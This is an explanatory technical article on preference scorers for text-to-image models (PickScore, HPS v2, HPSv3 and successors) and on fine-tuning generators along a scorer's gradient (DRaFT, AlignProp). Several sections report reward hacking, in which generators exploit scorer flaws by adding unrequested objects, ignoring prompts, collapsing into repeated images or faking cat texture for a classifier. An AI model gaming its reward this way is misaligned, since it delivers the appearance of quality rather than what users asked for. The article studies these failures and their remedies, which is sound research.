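Scorers seem to match human preferences better when they rank generators instead of single images. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user choices to rank 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale, then ranked the same combinations using each scorer's choices. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for HPS v1, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. In a separate test, people ranked images from nine such combinations for 100 COCO captions. The correlation with the human results was 0.92 for PickScore and −0.90 for FID, then the standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real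 photographs. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale explains FID's negative correlation, since higher guidance tends to produce vivid images, which people like but which look less like photographs.

### What "superhuman" means

Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore's performance as superhuman because its accuracy of 70.5% exceeds the 68.0% of human experts. The correct answer is the image picked by the user who wrote the prompt. The experts, who were friends and colleagues of the team, had to guess that choice knowing only the prompt. Someone who types "portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear" has some picture in mind, and may choose an image because the bear looks menacing enough. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore is beating annotators who don't know what the user wanted.

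PickScore has no access to the user's idea either, but it has the advantage of having learned what such users tend to pick from more than half a million choices.

The size of the lead also needs some care. The test set has only 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 2 points. A lead of 2.5 points could easily be luck. (Kirstain and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.142, but this covers only the variation between training runs.)

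The figure of 56.8% for random guessing looks odd for a choice between two images, and comes from the way the test treats ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, and half a point if either the prediction or the label is a tie but not both. Each scorer has a threshold below which a small difference in scores counts as a tie. A scorer with no useful information does best by always predicting a tie. If 68 of the 500 labels are ties, this strategy earns

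(68 × 1 + 432 × 0.5) / 500 = 56.8%

which is exactly the random baseline. The aesthetic predictor also got 56.8%, so it apparently did no better than calling everything a tie. PickScore's margin over knowing nothing is therefore 13.7 points, not 20.5.

The judges for HPD v2 didn't write the prompts, so there is no hidden intention to guess. HPS v2 still agrees with the labels 83.3% of the time, while one person agrees with another 78.1% of the time, because it learns average taste. Wu and colleagues found that one person agrees with the average of the group 85.0% of the time. This is higher than the agreement between two people because averaging removes most individual quirks.

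The calculation used above for ImageReward's annotators gives about the measured figure here too. If every pair were equally contentious and two people agreed 78.1% of the time, a judge who always chose the more popular image would match a random person 87.5% of the time. The measured rate is 85.0%, a little lower, as expected if some pairs are more contentious than others. A scorer that learns from many people can therefore predict the others' choices better than any one of them can, without having better judgment.

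This is useful for a company that wants to please most of its customers, but less so for a person with unusual taste, whose choices count as errors. A generator trained on such a scorer will also move towards the average preference, whatever the individual user prefers.

### What 224 pixels leave out

PickScore and HPS v2 both lose fine detail because they shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. If the original is 1,024 by 1,024, each pixel in the smaller version covers about 21 original pixels. An eye 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 4 pixels across, too few to show whether the pupil is round. People made their choices while looking at much sharper pictures, so some choices depend on details missing from the scorer's input. Wu and colleagues list the low resolution among the limitations of HPS v2.

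For backpropagation, the loss of detail has an exact consequence. Shrinking an image is, to a good approximation, a linear operation D, so the score has the form r(Dx), and its gradient with respect to the full image x is

Dᵀ∇r

The full image has 3 × 1,024² = 3,145,728 values and the small one has 3 × 224² = 150,528. The gradient is therefore confined to a space of 150,528 dimensions, under 5% of the total. Changing the image in any of the other 95% of independent directions leaves the score unchanged. A fine checkerboard pattern that averages out over neighbouring pixels is one such change. Training a generator on the score can't teach it to remove this pattern, and the score won't fall if training introduces it. Ma and colleagues doubled the width to 448 pixels for HPSv3, which still leaves about 81% of the directions with no gradient.

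Because the two scorers share a backbone and an input size, their agreement is also weak evidence of quality. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used several scorers to select training data for inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. Models trained on HPS v2's selections beat most of their competitors when public scorers judged the results. When GPT-4 judged them, this held for one of the two generators, but for the other, BrushNet, the model trained on PickScore's selections did much better. The paper suggests that HPS v2 shares biases with many other scorers, which could lead to reward hacking.

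### Do these scorers punish detail?

One candidate for a shared bias comes from CLIP's original training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP or BLIP mark down richly detailed images. CLIP learned to give high scores when an image and a caption carry the same information. A short prompt says little about lighting, texture or background, so an image that adds them contains a lot that the prompt doesn't mention. Ba and colleagues express the idea as

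CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · [I(v; t) + I(v | t)])

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v; t) is the information that the image shares with the text, and I(v | t) is everything else in the image. Take an image that fully covers a prompt with one unit of information. With one unit of extra detail its score is 1/√2, or 0.71, and with three units it is 0.5. The formula is better read as an analogy than as a derivation, because CLIP doesn't compute any of these quantities. But it does predict that scores should fall as pictures get richer.

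To test this, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models add details of style and atmosphere. Six generators made images from both the original and the expanded prompts. The table shows how the average score changed from the first set of images to the second.

| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | −0.027 | −0.266 | −0.003 | −0.294 |
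| SDXL | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.001 | −0.064 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | −0.014 | −0.041 | −0.001 | −0.022 |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | −0.022 | −0.083 | −0.001 | −0.097 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −0.014 | −0.081 | −0.001 | −0.082 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.007 | −0.015 | −0.001 | −0.122 |

Every change is negative, but the sizes differ greatly. CLIP's drop for SD 1.5 is a margin of 2.7 once the temperature is included, which is large. PickScore's drop for SD 3.5 Turbo is a margin of 0.022, equivalent to predicting that people would choose the rich image 49.5% of the time instead of 50%. Even its largest drop, for SD 1.5, corresponds to 43%. Learning from human choices seems to have removed most of CLIP's penalty but not reversed it.

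It is less clear whether a bonus would be right. Ba and colleagues' evidence that the rich images are better is mainly that language models wrote the prompts to make them better and that an aesthetic predictor scored them higher. Some users who ask for a tall building with a small bird presumably want just that.

Their remedy has two parts. The ICT score (short for "image-contained text") measures whether the image contains what the prompt asks for, and ignores anything extra. Its training labels start from the CLIP score but stop rising at a threshold θ:

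label = min(CLIP score / θ, 1)

Ba and colleagues applied this label to pairs from Pick-a-Pic, capping the rejected image's label at the preferred image's. To each pair they added a third image, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an enriched prompt, and always labeled it 1, the maximum. The HP ("high preference") score rates looks. It takes only the image as input and is trained to rank the enriched image above the preferred one and the preferred one above the rejected one. The final reward is the product of the two scores, so an image has to do reasonably well on both.

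The combined scorer averaged 88.8% accuracy, against 79.0% for PickScore. The whole gain came from pairs that include an enriched image, where it was right 100% of the time. Because a single generator made all of the enriched images, the scorer may only have learned to recognise that generator's style. On the pairs that people judged, the combined scorer got 66.4% and PickScore got 74.8%.

The combined scorer predicted users' choices less well than PickScore, but it was the better training signal for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Ba and colleagues trained this generator by sending each scorer's gradient through the last three of eight denoising steps. They tested the results on GenEval, which automatically checks whether images show the requested objects, colours and positions. Training with plain CLIP lowered the generator's score from 0.69 to 0.13. PickScore lowered it to 0.66, with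 the largest losses in colour, and the combined scorer raised it to 0.70. Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts, and preferred the generator trained on the combined scorer to the one trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time.

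## HPSv3: a larger scorer and the visual understanding it lost

One way to avoid CLIP's biases is to build the scorer on a different model. For HPSv3, released in August 2025, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with a VLM of about 7 billion parameters and collected HPDv3, a new dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. HPSv3 predicts people's choices better than most earlier scorers, but it seems to be worse than an ordinary VLM at detecting whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Preference training is probably part of the cause.

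### What 95% confidence means

HPDv3 adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, as well as good photographs. Ma and colleagues selected 57,759 photographs, had a VLM caption them, and gave the captions to several generators so annotators could compare a generated picture with a real one. The dataset also contains choices that users of the image service Midjourney made among their own images.

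Before starting, annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 answers from a panel of professional artists. Between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and fit with the text, and not to judge on fit alone. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, decisions took about 6 and 10 seconds on average.

Less than half of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs went through this process. The new annotations account for 652,000 pairs, and the rest come from Pick-a-Pic (350,000), HPD v2 (250,000), Midjourney users (150,000) and ImageReward's dataset (120,000).

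From the new annotations, Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. They explain on the model's download page that this confidence depends on the annotators' measured ability, so it can be much higher than the share of annotators who agreed. In their example, a vote of 12 to 7 has a confidence above 99.99%. As a simplified illustration, if each annotator finds the right answer 80% of the time, a lead of five votes gives odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or a confidence of 99.9%.

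Dropping the low-confidence pairs removes careless labels, but it also removes some informative pairs. People tend to disagree when two images are about equally good. Such pairs resemble the images a scorer compares when it is used to train a generator, which all come from the same model and prompt. People also tend to disagree when one image looks better and the other fits the prompt better. These pairs could teach a scorer how people weigh appearance against fit to the prompt.

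Like the filter, the loss discards disagreement between annotators. The training files list the winning image first, and the loss treats a 12 to 7 vote like a unanimous one. If it used the vote shares, that vote would favour a score margin of ln(12/7), or 0.54. With only the winner as the label, training on that pair pushes the margin up without limit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often failed to agree on ambiguous cases, which makes the dataset less reliable there.

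### A score with a spread

The loss has its own way of dealing with unreliable labels. HPSv3 outputs two numbers for each image, the mean m and the standard deviation s of a Gaussian (a bell curve) of possible scores. To predict a choice, imagine drawing a score for each image from its curve, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the two draws, and averaging the result over all possible draws:

P(a preferred to b) = ∬ σ(r_a − r_b) · N(r_a; m_a, s_a) · N(r_b; m_b, s_b) dr_a dr_b

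loss = −ln P(the preferred image wins)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and N(r; m, s) is the height of the Gaussian at r. The integral has no simple exact solution, but a standard approximation shows what the spread does:

P(a preferred to b) ≈ σ( (m_a − m_b) / √(1 + π(s_a² + s_b²)/8) )

With no spread, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the means differ by 2, the predicted probability is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the prediction is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. If both images instead have a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to 0.73, and the losses become 0.32 and 1.30. A wide spread lowers the loss for wrong predictions and raises it for correct ones. Training therefore tends to widen the spread for images whose comparisons are hard to predict, and a wrong label on such an image moves the means less.

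This improves accuracy only slightly over the same network trained with an ordinary ranking loss. The gain is between 0.1 and 0.7 points on three test sets. It is 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, but that test has only 500 pairs, so chance could explain most of the gain.

The spread also has no effect on a generator in normal use, because the published code uses the mean as the score. An image with a mean of 10 gets the same reward whether its standard deviation is 0.1 or 3.

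### Where the accuracy comes from

The table gives preference accuracy in percent on four test sets. For the last four rows, Ma and colleagues changed either the training data or the backbone.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
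| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv3 network, ImageReward data | 63.4 | 80.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| HPSv3 network, Pick-a-Pic data | 64.9 | 80.2 | 70.6 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 network, HPD v2 data | 66.6 | 82.3 | 64.4 | 62.6 |
| CLIP, HPSv3 data | 63.5 | 82.3 | 63.9 | 62.4 |

HPSv3 has the highest accuracy on three of the four test sets, and its lead is much larger on HPDv3 than on the others. But the larger backbone alone adds surprisingly little accuracy. When trained on Pick-a-Pic, the 7-billion-parameter network gets 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while PickScore gets 70.5% with a much smaller CLIP model. The larger network also gains little on ImageReward's data, and on HPD v2 it is a point behind HPS v2.

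New data alone does little either, since CLIP reaches only 63.5% on HPDv3 after training on the full HPSv3 mix. Reaching 76.9% takes both the new data and the larger scorer. CLIP may fall short partly because its text encoder takes in only the first 77 tokens, while the captions of HPDv3's photographs often run to a paragraph.

The scorer's size also matters. A 2-billion-parameter VLM trained on the HPSv3 data scored 66.3% on HPDv3 and 57.9% on ImageReward's test, below CLIP's 62.4% on the latter.

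Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for their confidence rule. If votes like 12 to 7 pass, disagreement among people may explain more of the older scorers' errors in the HPDv3 column than a reader would expect from that threshold.

### Generators trained on four scorers

Ma and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 in turn, using DanceGRPO, a group-based policy-gradient method, with its default settings and 300 training iterations for each scorer. In their view, all four scorers improved the images, and HPSv3 gave the most natural colours, smoother lighting and fewer distortions. Training on HPS v2 led the generator to add meaningless accessories, objects the prompt didn't mention, and decorative lights and spots. They consider these additions reward hacking and saw much less of it with HPSv3.

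This is fairly weak evidence. The comparison consists of sample images for ten prompts, without human ratings or other measurements. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is also an old generator whose images are in HPSv3's training set. DanceGRPO uses only the values of the score, so the experiment doesn't test HPSv3's gradient.

*HPSv3++*, a June 2026 paper on a successor, reports results for stronger generators. It used HPSv3 to train FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, a method similar to DanceGRPO. The GenEval score rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200, then fell to 0.825 by step 500. Over the same 500 steps, the HPS v2 score rose from 0.277 to 0.329, as did an aesthetic predictor's score. By these measures, the later images looked better but matched their prompts less well. SDXL's GenEval score also fell, from 0.869 to 0.803.

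### One image, two prompts

We would expect this pattern if HPSv3 can't reliably tell whether an image contains what the prompt asks for. Su and colleagues tested its visual understanding directly by giving it one image and two prompts, one true of the image and one false. Using a single image keeps differences in appearance from affecting the result. The scorer passes if it gives the true prompt the higher score, and guessing would pass 50% of the time.

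The prompts come from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground uses two captions with the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps objects and attributes in a caption. WhatsUp and part of CVBench test spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, while CountBench and another part of CVBench test counting.

For comparison, Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they took to be the VLM that HPSv3 started from. They asked it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the average also includes SugarCrepe's "add" and "replace" tests.

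| Test | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| CVBench, relations | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CVBench, counting | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
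| Average of all eight | 68.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| ImageReward test pairs | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.6 |

On spatial relations, the three older scorers score close to chance. Preference training probably didn't cause this, because plain CLIP scores 53.5% and 48.9% on the same two tests. A generator trained on one of these scorers gets almost no useful signal about whether an object is on the left or the right.

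HPSv3 does far better than the older scorers on spatial relations, but scores well below the untuned VLM on every test except CountBench. On SugarCrepe, it scores below even ImageReward. However, the last row shows that HPSv3 is 10.2 points ahead of the VLM at predicting people's choices. Part of that lead comes from training on the same kind of data, since HPSv3's training set includes 120,000 ImageReward pairs.

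The Bradley–Terry loss allows an arbitrary offset to the scores for each prompt, which may exaggerate the gap. In Winoground, each caption is true of one image and false of its partner, so random offsets would push accuracy towards 50% even if the scorer distinguished the images perfectly.

### The wrong base model

The comparison has a more basic problem, because HPSv3 didn't start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The HPSv3 paper names the older Qwen2-VL, and the settings that Ma and colleagues published with the software list the checkpoint as Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. The confusion may come from a tag on the model's download page, which lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model without image input.

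The 12.9-point gap between 89.4% and 76.5% therefore combines what HPSv3 lost in preference training with how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on Qwen2-VL-7B. If Qwen2-VL-7B had scored 83%, for example, preference training would account for only about half of the gap.

Su and colleagues have cleaner evidence that preference training causes forgetting. They trained two smaller VLMs on ImageReward's pairs, so the starting model is known in both cases. Average visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-2B and from 76.1% to 69.4% for SmolVLM2. The largest losses were on WhatsUp, where Qwen3-2B dropped from 91.2% to 73.2%.

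So the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size for HPSv3 is unknown. It could be larger than 7 points, because Ma and colleagues trained all of the network's weights on more than ten times as many pairs as Su and colleagues, who trained only the last nine layers of the language model in Qwen3-2B. Su and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged, so the forgetting in their model happened in the layers that combine text and image or in the new output layer.

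### Why gentler training didn't help

There are several standard ways to make a network forget less, and Su and colleagues tried three on Qwen3-2B.

They first tried to limit how much the network could change. One version used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train. Another version trained only the last four layers. Both preserved slightly more visual understanding but lost some preference accuracy, and neither came near the original VLM's visual understanding. Limiting the size of the change doesn't control its direction. If appearance alone decides most of the training pairs, training does little to preserve the ability to tell left from right.

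Earlier checkpoints had even worse visual understanding than later ones, so longer training wasn't the cause either. The new output layer may be part of the explanation, because it starts with random weights and learns only from preferences. Information about positions could therefore remain in the network without affecting the score.

The next remedy was to mix the weights of the original and the trained network:

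merged weights = (1 − λ) · original + λ · trained

Merging sometimes works because two networks with the same starting point can often be averaged without much damage. Here, preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, which means no merging, and visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints. Su and colleagues note that the theory behind merging covers only the task the network was trained on. The results were worst at small λ, possibly because the merged network used the trained network's output layer, which then received features quite different from those it was trained on.

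The third method did without a new output layer and trained the probability of "Yes" itself. For images a and b, where people preferred a, the loss was

−ln σ( P(Yes | a) − P(Yes | b) )

This kept most of the visual understanding, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with an ordinary scorer. Su and colleagues attribute this gap to the output's limited range. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the model can't predict the choice with more than 73% confidence, even for a pair on which everyone agrees, and the loss can't fall below 0.31.

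### CrossPairs

None of these methods changed what the preference data rewarded, so Su and colleagues changed the data. Their CrossPairs are training examples in the same format as their test, each with one image, one true prompt and one false prompt.

To see why this helps, split the score into the image's average score over all prompts, q(x), and a remainder t(x, c) that depends on how the image and the prompt fit together:

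r(x, c) = q(x) + t(x, c)

For an ordinary pair of images a and b, the margin is

[q(a) − q(b)] + [t(a, c) − t(b, c)]

and the scorer can lower the loss by improving q alone, which means learning which images look good whatever the prompt. For a CrossPair, the margin is

t(x, c₁) − t(x, c₂)

and q has dropped out. Knowing that the picture is pretty is no help.

Su and colleagues built 37,444 CrossPairs from five existing datasets without new annotation. They swapped colours and materials between objects, replaced "left" with "right" or "above" with "under", and changed correct counts by one. They mixed the CrossPairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's dataset and trained on both with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

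For Qwen3-2B, average visual understanding rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost the level of the original VLM, while accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs stayed at 66.3%. The WhatsUp score rose from 73.2% to 92.2%, but the score for CVBench's spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, even though two of the five training datasets cover spatial relations. For SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 lost points.

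CrossPairs remove one shortcut but may introduce another. A false prompt can sound odd, as "the table is on the cup" does, and a scorer could learn to mark down odd sentences without using the image. The results on MJ-Bench make this less of a concern. That test compares two generated images for the same prompt, so any effect of the sentence alone cancels, and CrossPairs still raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on actions rose by 6.9 points, although none of the CrossPairs were designed to teach actions.

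Su and colleagues report that generators using the CrossPairs scorer outperform those using other scorers on GenEval by an average of 4.0% when choosing the best of n images and 5.5% with reinforcement learning. The lead over the best rival is smaller. With 50 candidates from SD-Turbo, the CrossPairs scorer reached 64.5%, against 62.4% for HPSv3. With FLUX.1-schnell, it reached 78.1%, against 75.7% for the best rival, plain CLIP.

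Training the scorer with CrossPairs made only a marginal difference in selection but a large one in reinforcement learning. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on the scorer without CrossPairs, its GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With CrossPairs, it rose to 61.5%. A slight bias towards looks does limited harm in selection, but it accumulates in training because each update builds on the last.

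One sample image illustrates this bias. The prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

The evidence that CrossPairs preserve the images' aesthetic quality is weaker. An aesthetic predictor gave almost the same scores with and without them (6.42 both times for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 6.41 and 6.50 for SANA, another generator), but Su and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the trained generators' images.

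### HPSv3++ and SpatialScore

*HPSv3++* also addresses the mixing of looks and content, but by having people judge the two separately. Of its 212,000 image pairs, 95,000 are labelled for how well the images follow the text and 117,000 for looks. For each prompt, annotators saw six images from Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator, and picked the best and worst on each quality. Because one generator made all six, the scorer can't succeed by recognising which model made an image.

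Training has two stages, starting from a version of HPSv3 that uses a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first stage learns the new pairs while protecting what HPSv3 learned from the old ones. At each step, the program computes a gradient g from new pairs and a gradient h from old pairs. If the two point in conflicting directions (g·h < 0), it replaces g with

g − (g·h / |h|²) · h

The result is perpendicular to h, so a small step along it leaves the loss on those old pairs almost unchanged. This protects what HPSv3 learned about preferences, but it doesn't specifically protect the VLM's original visual understanding, because h also comes from preference pairs.

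The second stage gives the scorer two more inputs, an estimate of how capable the generator is and the current step of reinforcement learning. It also trains the scorer on unlabelled images, with a loss that spreads out the scores within a group. It does this because images become more alike as a generator trains, which makes HPSv3's scores bunch together. In one example, their standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The table shows preference accuracy in percent.

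| Scorer | HPDv3 | Looks | Following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After the first stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| HPSv3++ | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The last two columns are probably too high, especially for HPSv3, because the team removed human labels when both HPSv3 and a large VLM disagreed with them. The jump on HPDv3 came in the second stage, which includes a loss that ranks images from different generators against each other. HPDv3's pairs mostly come from different generators, so the scorer may have learned to recognise the stronger generator. Recognising generators can't explain the gain in following the text, where both images in a pair come from Qwen-Image.

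HPSv3++ was a better training signal than HPSv3. FLUX.1-dev ended with a GenEval score of 0.903 when trained with HPSv3++ and 0.825 with HPSv3, although its CLIP score, another rough measure of fit with the prompt, fell more with HPSv3++. Twelve people compared Qwen-Image's results on 100 prompts and preferred the version trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The paper says that the visual differences were less obvious with gentler training settings, and that generators can still raise their scores through flaws the scorer misses, such as subtle structural errors and repetitive patterns.

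*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) introduces SpatialScore, a scorer specialized for spatial relations. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations and then changed one or more of them. In one example, a frying pan and a kettle trade places on a stove. The same generator made an image from each version, and people discarded pairs in which the first image was wrong or the second didn't differ as intended. From 80,000 pairs that passed this check, the scorer learned to prefer the first image under the original prompt. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA as its backbone and the same kind of Gaussian score as HPSv3.

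SpatialScore was right on 95.8% of 365 test pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95.1%, GPT-5 on 89.0% and HPSv3 on 65.2%. PickScore got 50.9%, again close to guessing. SpatialScore's lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance, and the test pairs come from the same procedure and the same three generators as the training pairs. Still, a 7-billion-parameter scorer that roughly matches Gemini here is useful, because Tang and colleagues consider the large commercial models too expensive to query throughout a training run.

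Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 60.2% on this test, lower than HPSv3. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Su and colleagues. Here the VLM had to pick the better of two images shown together, for long prompts with many objects. A VLM that can check a short caption against one image may still be bad at this.

Tang and colleagues then used SpatialScore to train FLUX.1-dev with a version of Flow-GRPO. Its GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.78, and its score on the position subtask rose from 0.19 to 0.37. (*HPSv3++* reports 0.87 for the same generator before any further training, so GenEval figures from the two papers aren't comparable.) On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the overall score rose from 82.9 to 85.0. A FLUX.1-dev model trained on GenEval's own automatic checks scored only 57.0 on DPG-Bench and sometimes left out objects named in the prompt.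 Those checks use an object detector and short template prompts, so they didn't reward the generator for staying able to follow longer ones.

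## DRaFT and its successors: following a fixed scorer's gradient

A generator trained with a scorer's gradient can improve very quickly, but it can exploit the scorer's flaws just as quickly. The methods below all keep the scorer's weights fixed, so training does not correct those flaws. ReFL sent the gradient through a single late denoising step. DRaFT and AlignProp, both from later in 2023, can send it through the entire denoising process.

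### From the score back to the weights

Write x_T for the starting noise and x_0 for the finished latent. At each step, a typical sampler computes

x_{t−1} = a_t·x_t + b_t·ε(x_t)

where ε(x_t) is the network's estimate of the noise, and a_t and b_t are fixed numbers. The decoder turns x_0 into an image, and the scorer gives that image the score r. Backpropagation runs through the same operations in reverse:

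1. From the score to the pixels, it computes the reward gradient ∇r.
2. From the pixels to the latent, it computes g_0 = Bᵀ∇r, where B is the derivative of the decoded image with respect to x_0.
3. From each latent to the noisier one before it, it computes g_t = (a_t·I + b_t·∂ε/∂x_t)ᵀ g_{t−1}, where I is the identity matrix.
4. From the latents to the weights θ, it adds up one term for every step, because every step uses the same weights:

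dr/dθ = Σ_t b_t·(∂ε(x_t)/∂θ)ᵀ g_{t−1}

With all the terms included, this is the exact gradient of the score for that starting noise.

### Memory, and a shorter chain

Computing these derivatives requires the network's intermediate results from every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 gigabytes of memory for one image. Fifty chained steps would take about 1 terabyte.

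AlignProp and DRaFT both reduce memory use in two ways. They train only a LoRA correction, which halves the memory to about 500 gigabytes, according to Prabhudesai and colleagues. They also use gradient checkpointing, which stores only each step's input latent and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This cuts the total to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation per update.

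Even with the memory problem solved, the full chain works badly. The third operation above multiplies the gradient by one matrix per step. If each matrix made the gradient 10% larger, it would be about 107 times as large when it reached the first of 50 denoising steps. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded as the chain got longer. Limiting the gradient's size helped the full chain considerably, but it still performed worse than shorter chains.

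The DRaFT-K variant keeps only the gradient terms for the last K steps. This saves computation, but it can also change the gradient's direction. For K above 30, the full and one-step gradients were nearly at right angles, so following them would change the weights in almost unrelated ways.

The low-variance variant, DRaFT-LV, gets more out of each image. Generating an image takes 50 runs of the network, but the one-step gradient comes from the last run alone and depends on the small amount of noise left at that point. DRaFT-LV takes the finished latent, adds a fresh sample of that noise, removes it with one run of the network, and scores the result. Doing this twice per image and adding up the gradients costs about 10% more computation, and Clark and colleagues found that the generator learned about twice as fast. (The repeats average out the randomness of the last step, but not the differences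 between prompts or images.)

### What DRaFT achieved in 2023

DRaFT's 200-fold speed advantage over policy-gradient training comes from a small test. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps, the prompts were 45 animal names, and the scorer was an aesthetic predictor. The policy-gradient method, DDPO, needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

In a larger test, Clark and colleagues trained on HPS v2 for 10,000 updates, which took about 8 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The table shows the average HPS v2 score on test prompts.

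| Method | Steps with a gradient | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT | 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1 | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 1 | 0.3427 |

The exact gradient performed worst. DRaFT can work with a gradient from the last sampling step alone, but Clark and colleagues found that the LoRA correction had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much.

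These scores are too high to take at face value. With HPS v2's temperature of about 100, the rise from 0.2695 to 0.3536 is a margin of 8.4, which predicts that people would choose the new image more than 4,000 times for every time they chose the old one. People agree about pictures far less reliably than that. Training on PickScore instead raised the HPS v2 score to only 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain. Some of the remaining gain could be real improvement that PickScore doesn't reward, but much of it is probably specific to HPS v2.

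AlignProp's results on chain length suggest the opposite. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through the full chain made Stable Diffusion 1.5 collapse within two epochs, after which it produced the same image for every prompt. They avoided this by choosing a random number of backpropagation steps between 0 and 50 for each update. After 100 epochs on HPS v2, the random chain scored 0.330, compared with 0.314 for ten steps and 0.291 for one.

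Computing time explains part of the disagreement. A later comparison gave each method two hours on four A100 GPUs, and AlignProp came last of six on HPS v2.1. However, Clark and colleagues found that shorter chains worked better even with the same number of updates, so differences between the two teams' settings must matter too.

Unlike DRaFT, AlignProp was tested with human raters. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 500 answers to each question about generators trained on HPS v2. They preferred AlignProp's image quality to the original generator's in 79.2% of comparisons and to ReFL's in 71.2%. For agreement with the text, they preferred AlignProp in 65.6% and 65.0% of comparisons, respectively. Following HPS v2's gradient therefore improved images in people's judgment, at least when the starting point was Stable Diffusion 1.5. AlignProp also reached an HPS v2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes,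 while DDPO took about 23 hours.

### How the images went wrong

DRaFT also had milder failures than the collapse into near-copies. Training on HPS v2 made pictures more colourful but less like photographs. A generator trained on several scorers added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Clark and colleagues also trained a generator to draw animals, such as a mouse, that a standard image classifier would label "cat". The generator kept each animal's shape but gave it cat-like texture, because the classifier relied mostly on texture. A preference scorer's gradient will likewise favour whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be what people based their choices on.

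Dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network, didn't prevent the collapse in diversity, even at a rate of 95% in the aesthetic predictor. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch made the images more varied, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them overly stylised.

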